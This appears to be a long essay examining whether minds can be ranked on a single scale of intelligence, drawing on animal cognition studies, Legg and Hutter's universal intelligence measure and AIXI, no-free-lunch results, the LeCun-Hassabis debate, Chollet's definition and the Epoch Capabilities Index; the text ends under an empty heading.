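In a simple model, two minds are drawn at random from a population in which every ability follows a bell curve. If the abilities are uncorrelated, each mind has an even chance of being better at any one of them. The chance that one mind dominates the other by being better at all *k* abilities is therefore 2 × (½)<sup>*k*</sup>.

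If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, the chance that one of two minds leads on all *k* abilities is 2/(*k* + 1). One mind's lead on each ability then has two parts that vary equally, one common to all the abilities and one specific to that ability. The mind leads on everything only if the common part in its favour is larger than every specific part against it. The common part therefore has to be the largest of *k* + 1 similar random numbers, which has a chance of 1/(*k* + 1). Either mind could be the one that leads, so the total chance is twice that.

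| Number of abilities | Chance that one mind dominates, no correlation | Chance that one mind dominates, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | about 1 in 5 |
| 100 | about 1 in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> | about 1 in 50 |

When abilities correlate, one mind is far more likely to be better than another at all of them, but this is still rare if the list of abilities is long enough. A rough ranking by average ability is more reliable. With ten abilities that correlate at 0.5, the mind with the higher average is ahead on any particular ability about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if the abilities are uncorrelated. Such a ranking is useful despite its many mistakes. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander claims no more than this when he writes that intelligence need only exist "in the normal fuzzy way that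 all concepts exist".

Kelly expects abilities to be negatively correlated. He applies an engineer's rule that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. This is persuasive for designs with equal resources. The human in the example has 18 points, and another 18-point design could gain in calculation only by losing somewhere else. But System Y has 21 points, and trade-offs do not rule it out if its builders have more resources. Brains and computers both vary greatly in size.

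### Animals and the ladder of nature

Animals are the best test of whether abilities are independent, because they differ far more than people do. Kelly prefers a circular diagram by the biologist David Hillis to the traditional ladder of nature, which has fish near the bottom, then reptiles and mammals, and humans at the top. The diagram has the earliest life forms at the centre and all living species on the rim. Kelly points out that all living species have been evolving for equally long.

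In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised psychologists who compared rats, cats and monkeys as if these were successive stages in the evolution of intelligence. Cats did not descend from rats, and monkeys did not descend from cats. Genetic studies have since shown that rats are more closely related to monkeys than to cats.

However, a branching family tree does not prevent us from ranking species by what they can do. Body weight and running speed evolved on the same branching tree, and we can rank species by either. Hodos and Campbell showed that a ranking of living animals is not a record of how they evolved, but this leaves open whether animals can be ranked by intelligence, which only tests of the animals can answer.

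It is hard to design tests that compare species fairly. In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman trained animals to choose whichever of two options gave food, then repeatedly switched which one did. Rats made fewer mistakes with each switch, but his fish did not improve, and he concluded that fish learn in a different way. Later experimenters changed the training conditions and found that goldfish did improve. An animal may fail because it isn't hungry or can't see the signals well, so a low score need not mean low ability. In the 1980s Euan Macphail argued that no experiment had yet ruled out such explanations, and that all non-human vertebrates might be equally intelligent. Few of his colleagues agreed, but the problem he raised affects every comparison between species.

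Kelly's example is the squirrel, which he says can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years. He cites no study, and the experimental evidence is more modest. In 1991 Lucia Jacobs and Emily Liman let grey squirrels bury ten hazelnuts each and returned the squirrels to the site up to 12 days later. The squirrels found more of their own nuts than nuts that other squirrels had buried nearby.

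Clark's nutcracker is a stronger case. This North American bird hides tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and lives on them through the winter. In 1995 Deborah Olson and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three species of jay that depend less on stored food. The nutcrackers were much better than the jays at remembering where a spot had appeared, but had no such advantage at remembering its colour. Evolution had apparently improved their memory for places without improving their memory in general, as we would expect from the independence premise.

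#### The chimpanzee memory experiments

The most famous claim that an animal outperforms humans at a mental task comes from a 2007 study by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa at Kyoto University. They tested chimpanzees that had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, and white squares soon covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals.

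A young chimpanzee, Ayumu, and a group of university students were each right about 80 per cent of the time when the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed at about 80. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

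But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy at 210 milliseconds. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported in 2010 that two students they had trained did better than Ayumu. The experiments therefore show that a chimpanzee can match practised humans on this task, but not that chimpanzees are better at it. Even a match is surprising if one expects humans to be far ahead at everything.

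In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher David Barack and the AI researcher Andrew Jaegle argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, other agents and culture. They compare it to lighting a bulb, which a battery, a wire and a socket can do together but none of them can do alone. They infer that there is no common measure for comparing the intelligences of different agents.

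This inference goes too far. We can compare two batteries by putting each into the same circuit, and Silberberg and Kearns did something similar when they gave people practice closer to Ayumu's. But such a comparison holds only in the chosen context, so anyone ranking minds overall would still have to decide which contexts to include and how much each counts.

#### A general factor across primates

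In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about physical things, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities. Others were social, such as learning from a demonstration or following someone's gaze.

| | Physical tests, correct | Social tests, correct |
|---|---|---|
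| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 35% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks involving objects, but far better on tasks involving people. Older children would presumably have done better on both, and the apes had to learn from human demonstrators, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Still, a single quantity describes these results poorly.

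In 2006, however, Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published results from nine kinds of laboratory experiment on many primate species and found that some groups of primates did consistently better than others. Great apes did best, and there was little sign that particular groups had special strengths in particular tests.

Simon Reader and colleagues took their evidence mainly from the wild. For 62 primate species, they counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food, and adjusted the counts for how much researchers had studied each species. In 2011 they reported that species scoring high on one measure tended to score high on the other four. A single component accounted for about 65 per cent of the variance, as it would if every pair of measures correlated at about 0.56. This component also correlated with brain size and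 with performance in laboratory learning tests.

Among primates, then, many abilities are far from independent, and a rough ranking of species is reasonable. But the evidence has weaknesses. Observers may be readier to report tool use in species they already consider clever. All five behaviours are ones that humans find interesting, and none resembles the nutcracker's memory for places. Results for individual chimpanzees conflict. Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in 2010, but William Hopkins and colleagues found one in 2014. Primates also have similar bodies and brains, so we can infer little from a correlation among them about how a gorilla compares with an octopus, let alone with a machine.

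### Whether some weightings are better than others

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any attempt to build an unbiased list of tasks and weights is either hopeless or liable to produce many equally plausible results. But some weightings are plainly worse than others. One that gave half the total weight to telling shades of beige apart might be useful to a paint company, but it would be absurd as a measure of intelligence.

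One natural way to choose weights is by what people want done. Discussing Bostrom's book on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson defined intelligence as an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He wrote that, measured by economic value, humans did most of the mental tasks worth doing. This weighting has a rationale, but it measures usefulness, which can change while minds stay the same. When calculators became cheap, fast mental arithmetic lost value, though the people who were good at it were as good as before. Another proposal, from theoretical computer science, is to give simpler environments more weight.

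Hanson had attacked the idea of general intelligence more directly in *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post that Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists among Hanson's main pieces on AI alignment. Hanson imagined someone who discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including the theory itself, and soon improves the whole world. The story is silly because nothing connects the many ways in which things can be better, and Hanson thought a grand theory of intelligence was not much more promising.

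A commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that a better cup of tea and a better car have no mechanism in common, whereas many kinds of intelligent behaviour might. I also expect the comparison would wrongly imply that literacy isn't a single skill. Literacy serves thousands of unrelated purposes, from following recipes to checking contracts, yet it is one skill that people can have more or less of.

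Hanson's other argument is stronger. He thinks a brain contains many specialised modules and that most tasks use several of them. Some people would then be better than others at most tasks even if the modules varied independently, much as in Thomson's sampling theory. On this view, general intelligence is real as an average, but there is no one place to improve it. He compares someone who hopes to find one to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and tries to forge it in his workshop. Hanson still expected machines to eventually become better than people at almost all mental tasks. The argument from many abilities counts more against sudden, general improvement than against machines that surpass humans.

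### What Davis thought depended on a single dimension

Davis argued that Bostrom's forecast of a rapid rise to superintelligence depended on intelligence being a single quantity. Bostrom had written an equation in which the growth of a system's intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the system improves itself, its effort increases with its intelligence, so growth can speed up. Davis expected Bostrom to call the single quantity a simplification, but thought important parts of the argument became much weaker without it.

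Processing speed and brain size are related to intelligence and can each be measured on a single scale, but Davis saw no clear connection between these and what a mind can do. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do all the same things in ten times the time. Bostrom supposed that a superintelligence would compare to a human as a human does to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the difference were more like that between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

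The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI pointed out that Bostrom had called his equations illustrations, and had said that one could instead represent a mind's abilities as a surface in many dimensions. He had also imagined learning that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, and remarked that we would have no idea what it could do.

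MIRI preferred a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, which replaces intelligence with programming ability. If we can build a system that programs better than we do, it may be able to build a still better programmer, and so on. Other abilities will rise too if they go along with programming. Suppose that *P* measures a system's programming ability and *C* its ability in chemistry, and that they grow at the rates

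growth of *P* = *aP*

growth of *C* = *bP*

where *a* is positive. Programming grows exponentially. Chemistry grows with it if *b* is positive, and stays where it was if *b* is zero.

MIRI is right that the argument can do without a single scale. But the argument then depends on what *b* is for chemistry and for every other ability that matters, so MIRI listed this among the main open questions. Davis's objection still applies in a different form. Bostrom doesn't have to assume that intelligence is one quantity, but he does have to explain why improvements in one ability would carry over to the others.

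MIRI also defended the use of vague quantities with the example of a Sumerian merchant who, shortly after the invention of writing, predicts that society's level of knowledge will rise faster and faster. Nobody could measure that level, and it covers many kinds of progress, but the merchant would have been broadly right. The example supports rough talk of more and less intelligence, but not any particular forecast of how fast intelligence will grow.

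### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose to describe minds by how closely they resemble ours, calling human intelligence familiar and AI strange. A mind is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also works in the same way. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, checks only for outward familiarity. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either because it has no body to feed and did not evolve. We should therefore expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

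The main example is the adversarial image, a photograph altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. A program that correctly recognised the original confidently misidentifies the altered version. Many critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation in 2019. They made tiny changes to photographs so that a program misidentified each one, for example as a cat when it showed a dog, and then labelled each photograph with the program's wrong answer. To a person, the labels simply looked wrong. The researchers trained a new program on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. In one version, with ten kinds of object, the new program was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that people cannot see but that really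 help to tell cats from dogs.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one absurd error does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. If intelligence had a single dimension, they say, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would place a program far below humans. This follows only if tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone, so that whoever fails an easy task will fail the harder ones. It also assumes that the error was not a slip. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against a computer, and nobody concluded that he was a weak player.

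If a mistake comes from a strange mind rather than a slip, the same kind of mistake should recur, as it does with image programs. This reasoning could be misused to dismiss any failure as mere strangeness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by holding that a single success proves as little as a single failure, so only performance across many goals and environments can show how general a system's intelligence is.

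### Realists and pluralists about intelligence

Researchers who accept all these results may still disagree about what they mean. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many such disagreements to two often unstated views. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity, that science can discover what it is, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to the circumstances in which it developed, and that no common standard exists for ranking them.

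Realists and pluralists disagree even about how to describe an ant finding its way home. A desert ant keeps track of how far and in which directions it has walked, so it can head straight home across bare ground. The same method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that ants and humans have different approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path. A pluralist would answer that path planning is a human description, and that an ant and a person, living in different worlds, have no problem in common.

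Taken that far, pluralism is hard to accept, because we can put food and a nest at known places and count how often an ant or a person gets back, regardless of what is happening inside either of them. Oldenburg and colleagues also object that if every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

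Realism also has a difficulty, because different systems may be best with different amounts of time or memory. For this reason, Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists need not rank all systems on a line. Someone could believe in a universal capacity and still accept only a partial order of minds. Someone with that belief could also test each ability separately because nobody yet knows how to measure the whole.

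Realists and pluralists read the primate studies differently. A realist takes the component that accounts for 65 per cent of the variance as a sign of a general capacity, and the remaining 35 per cent as measurement error and local detail. A pluralist would point out that humans chose the five behaviours, and would look for specialised abilities in the remaining 35 per cent.

Oldenburg and colleagues contrast two well-known papers on AI. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft took GPT-4's success in many fields as a sign of early general intelligence, and described its failures as missing components that engineers could add. Melanie Mitchell had warned in a 2021 paper against treating success at particular tasks as a first step towards general intelligence. She repeated a joke by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb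 a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell wrote two years before GPT-4 appeared, so she and Bubeck's group were not interpreting the same results, but their papers show how differently the two sides would interpret them.

Part of this disagreement can be tested. If realists are right, training a system in one field should often help it in others, and its weaknesses should shrink together as it improves. Pluralists would expect a system's gains to stay mostly within the fields its builders worked on. The result would show how much the choice of weights matters, though not which weights are correct.

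## A formula for ranking every possible agent

Critics of the ranking claim say that nothing settles how much each task should count. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes to settle this by including every task that a computer could set and giving simpler tasks more weight. Its formula gives any agent, whether person, animal or program, a single number between 0 and 1. It is the most explicit attempt at a one-dimensional scale for all minds, which makes it easier to see what the ranking depends on.

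### The terms of the formula

Legg and Hutter start from a definition close to Pinker's, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. An agent is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far, so a person pressing buttons counts as one. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time.

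The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

where μ stands for an environment and Σ means that we add up the results for all computable environments, those whose behaviour a computer program can describe.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Adding up rewards over time requires a choice about how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid setting a time limit by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The balance between early and late rewards then depends on the environment.

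K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long record of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it. The length also depends on the programming language, or, more formally, on the reference machine that runs the programs.

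The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a complexity of 2 bits has a weight of ¼, and one with 12 bits has a weight of 1/4,096. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many and the total would be infinite. They based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test.

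A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine a highly complex, unpredictable environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds in it.

The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. A program that records which actions have earned reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, scores above an agent that acts at random. It also scores above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, because Deep Blue would do very well in one fairly complex environment but fail in almost all the simple ones. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. They thought people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses.

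Someone who accepts Occam's razor can still question the weights. An environment whose shortest description is 100 bits longer than another's gets about 10<sup>30</sup> times less weight, so any single environment as rich as a hospital or a law court adds almost nothing to the total. Occam's razor is a principle about what to believe, and it doesn't follow that success in a simple world matters more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. Oldenburg and colleagues argue that adding up the results also assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in any other, which a pluralist would deny.

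### AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had introduced in 2000. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations so far.
2. It gives each one a probability, starting from the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> and adjusting for how well that environment predicts the observations.
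3. For each possible action, it works out the total future reward to expect if it continues to act as well as it can.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

If two environments fit the observations equally well and their shortest descriptions are 10 and 13 bits long, AIXI treats the first as eight times as likely as the second.

The scale therefore has an upper limit, though no machine can reach it. Finding the shortest program that describes something requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of these run forever, and no general method can identify every program that does. This makes both K and AIXI uncomputable. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were computable, calculating future rewards would take hopelessly long.

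AIXI is also far from omniscient, as another of their examples helps show. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each, asking "Yes or No?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player would say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player too dull to notice the pattern might say no and survive. An ideal reasoner with the same evidence would say yes, because intelligence in this sense means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one has seen.

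Researchers can only approximate the measure. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, which means that a computer can keep getting closer to an agent's score with no point at which it must stop. One approach is to test agents in a large sample of environments and replace K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time.

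José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-Test, in which people continue sequences of letters, each with a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g) has a complexity of 12. Human results on the test were reasonable. But the test covers only pattern-spotting, and Legg and Hutter objected that success in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

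### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose agent P gets the full reward of 1 in environment A, agent Q gets the full reward in environment B, and each gets nothing in any other environment. On one reference machine, A has a complexity of 2 and B has 5. A second machine has a short built-in command for B and none for A, so the two complexities are swapped.

| | First machine | Second machine |
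|---|---|---|
| Complexity of A | 2 | 5 |
| Complexity of B | 5 | 2 |
| Score of P | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Score of Q | 0.03 | 0.25 |

P is eight times ahead on the first machine and Q is eight times ahead on the second, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine can greatly change the formula's weights. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for the programs of any other, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length, *c* bits, to any complexity. Computer scientists usually consider this harmless, because *c* bits hardly matter for a string with a complexity of a billion bits. But the formula turns lengths into weights, so *c* extra bits can divide a weight by 2<sup>*c*</sup>. Even a 10-bit interpreter, which would be extremely short, could divide a weight by 1,024.

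Legg and Hutter call their measure "objective", but they concede that the ranking of agents can depend on which machine is used. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple.

### Bad universal priors

Eight years later, Hutter helped show how large the effect can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call their own results "entirely negative". They study universal priors, the sets of weights that come from different reference machines. AIXI uses a universal prior as its starting beliefs, and the intelligence measure uses one to weight environments. These two priors can come from different machines.

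Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as always doing nothing, there is a possible world that is normal as long as the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. They call this outcome hell, and they show that some reference machine gives this world a very high weight.

Suppose AIXI starts about 99 per cent sure that it is in such a world. While it obeys the rule, this world looks exactly like a normal one, so no observation can make it less sure. If it broke the rule, it could expect at most about 0.0099 of the maximum reward, because it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of getting any. It therefore obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 of the maximum from doing so. If the rule predicts a series of bits and gets only a third of them right, AIXI will follow it and do worse than random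 guessing.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as any agent could, measured with the weights of an ordinary machine. Changing the measure can also give an unaltered AIXI a low score. Suppose an environment gives zero reward for ever after AIXI's first action and full reward for ever after any other first action. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, one can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

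Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find the machines that others most easily simulate, and proved that the method gives no stable answer. Another idea is to allow only machines that can run a standard machine's programs with a short interpreter, and whose programs the standard machine can run with a short interpreter. But the dogmatic machine above needs only about 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the interpreter in the other direction need not be long either if the rule is as simple as doing nothing. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine.

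The results show that some machine produces each absurd ranking, but most people would reject those machines, so it doesn't follow that every comparison is arbitrary. If every machine that people consider reasonable puts the simple learning program above the random agent, that comparison is sound. Similarly, people can agree that planning should count for no more than 40 per cent without agreeing on an exact weight. This gives a partial order that depends on a judgement about which machines are reasonable, which is much less than an objective number for every agent.

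Dominance doesn't help here either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents would choose different actions in some situation, then one environment leads to that situation and rewards the first agent's choice forever while punishing the second's, and another environment does the reverse. Even Aaronson's fast Einstein would not dominate the historical one, because if they ever acted differently, some environment would reward the historical Einstein's choice. One agent can dominate another only if we restrict the list of environments.

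AIXI has trouble partly because it may explore too little to discover that its starting beliefs are wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration can help, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that one were real. But Leike and Hutter point out that one such explorer has to take actions it knows are very likely to be dangerous. Exploration also improves only the agent, so the measure still needs a reference machine.

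### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that if a finite number of problems are all given equal weight, all search methods that never check the same place twice do equally well on average. This is one of several results known as no-free-lunch theorems.

Imagine ten closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain a coin. There are 1,024 possible arrangements, and we give them all equal weight. A searcher opens one box at a time and can use what was in the earlier boxes to choose the next. Whatever the searcher has seen so far, any given unopened box contains a coin in exactly half of the arrangements that are still possible. Every method therefore finds an average of two coins in the first four boxes. Opening a box beside a coin already found works well when coins are clustered and badly when they are spread out, and the gains and losses cancel out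 over all 1,024 arrangements.

The standard reply is that the actual world is not an even mixture of all possible worlds. People and animals plainly learn from the past, which would be impossible in an even mixture. After finding coins in the first nine boxes, the searcher would still have only a 50 per cent chance of finding one in the tenth.

The theorem therefore sets no limit on how far one mind can surpass another in the actual world, but it shows that a ranking needs some assumption about which problems matter or are likely to arise. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reference machine supplies this assumption.

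### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said, humans are terrible at chess compared with machines because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory. In an earlier talk, described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he said our intelligence seems general because we can only imagine the problems that we are able to imagine.

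Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. But he said that brains are "extremely general", because such a system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that it was amazing that people had invented chess, science and 747s with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

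Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as doing well across all computable environments. For Hassabis, general intelligence is the ability to learn, in principle, any computable task. As he words it, this claim is too strong, because no computable method can learn to predict every computable pattern. It is true that a person with a pencil and unlimited paper could carry out any program. But so could a cheap home computer or a programmable pocket calculator with unlimited memory, so generality in this sense can't distinguish a genius from either machine.

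LeCun's argument has the opposite problem, because it would count every mind as narrow, even a superintelligence. He and his co-authors later wrote that the human mind can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. One kind of function is a rule that gives a yes or no answer to every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts. There are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, so writing down a typical rule takes about 10<sup>30</sup> bits, far more than all the world's computers could store. Neither humans nor any machine we might build could learn most such rules.

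The more useful question is how widely a mind can learn about real-world problems with the time and memory it has. Chess shows that performance far above that of the best humans is possible in at least one activity. Hassabis's examples show that human learning extends well beyond anything evolution could have selected for directly. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". He therefore accepts a strong version of the claim that intelligence can extend beyond the human level, even though he rejects the idea of general intelligence.

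### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In February 2026, LeCun and his colleagues followed with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which calls on researchers to give up general intelligence as a goal. They propose aiming instead for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that even if the brain could run any program in principle, with finite time, memory and attention it handles very few of the possible problems.

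Their case for specialisation is partly mathematical. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a specialist will do better at its own task. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and conclude that the AI we use for proteins should not also be the one that folds our laundry.

This argument works if tasks have nothing in common, but as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, effort on one task also helps with others when they share a structure. AlphaFold shows that a specialised program can be excellent, but not that it would outperform a general system with the same resources. Goldfeder and colleagues also call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. But a measure can be useful even if nothing can reach its maximum.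 We can compare the speeds of spacecraft, for example, even though none can reach the speed of light.

The proposed metric again raises the problem of how to weight tasks, because one system may learn languages faster and another games. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility". They don't define the term, and they say its exact definition is largely separate from their argument. That may be true of their case for specialisation, but a ranking of learners would depend on the definition.

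### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can build the skill in or supply it through practice. For example, a program that checks every possible game of noughts and crosses plays perfectly but never has to deal with anything new.

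*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies Chollet's definition of intelligence to the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the system needed. His full definition also takes into account how much the new situations differ from those the system has already met. He wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and he designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC for this purpose.

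Chollet differs most clearly from Legg and Hutter over a machine that contains only an enormous table of stored answers. Legg and Hutter say they would not care how such a machine worked, as long as it succeeded in a wide range of environments. For Chollet, the answers are knowledge that someone else put in, so success with them shows little intelligence. His definition captures something theirs leaves out, but *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, expresses doubt that everything we mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently.

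To get a number from Chollet's definition, we have to decide how to compare built-in knowledge with experience. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new game. The first starts with no relevant knowledge and needs 100 practice games. The second starts with 20 useful rules and needs only 10. If we count each rule as *p* games, the second program has used the equivalent of 10 + 20*p* games, so it is more efficient than the first if *p* is below 4.5 and less efficient if *p* is higher. Chollet measures such quantities with algorithmic information theory, the field that Kolmogorov complexity comes from, so his numbers also depend on a reference machine.

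Chollet also has to choose which tasks to include. He limits generality to tasks "that fit within the human experience" and calls it general only "in a limited sense". He considers universality an unreasonable goal for AI, even if it covers only tasks that are practical to tackle in our universe. Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms, but the restriction makes Chollet's measure easier to use, because researchers can give people and machines the same unfamiliar problems. The measure covers only how efficiently an agent learns tasks within human experience, so a dolphin would get no credit for quickly learning to find fish by echolocation.

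## Whether the test results of AI systems fall on one line

Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's can rank systems only after someone chooses a reference machine or a list of tasks. That choice would matter much less if systems that did well on one test also did well on nearly all the others, because most reasonable weightings would then rank the systems similarly. Researchers can check this for AI systems by comparing their scores on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

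### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark distinguishes between models only for a short time, because at first they all score near zero and a few years later the best ones all score near 100 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, using about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

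They assume that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1, it gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| −3 | 5% |
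| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99% |

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A scores 73 per cent on an easy benchmark, model B scores 27 per cent on a hard one, and a third model scores 88 per cent on the easy one and 50 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is 2 units above the easy benchmark and level with the hard one, so the hard one is 2 units more difficult. A is 1 unit above the easy benchmark. B is 1 unit below the hard benchmark, so B is also 1 unit above the easy one, and the two models are equally capable.

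The method assumes that a single scale exists and places every model on it. Ho and colleagues call this assumption "over-simplified", but they found the resulting order plausible, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro near the top of the models available at the time. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering.

### What a point on the index means

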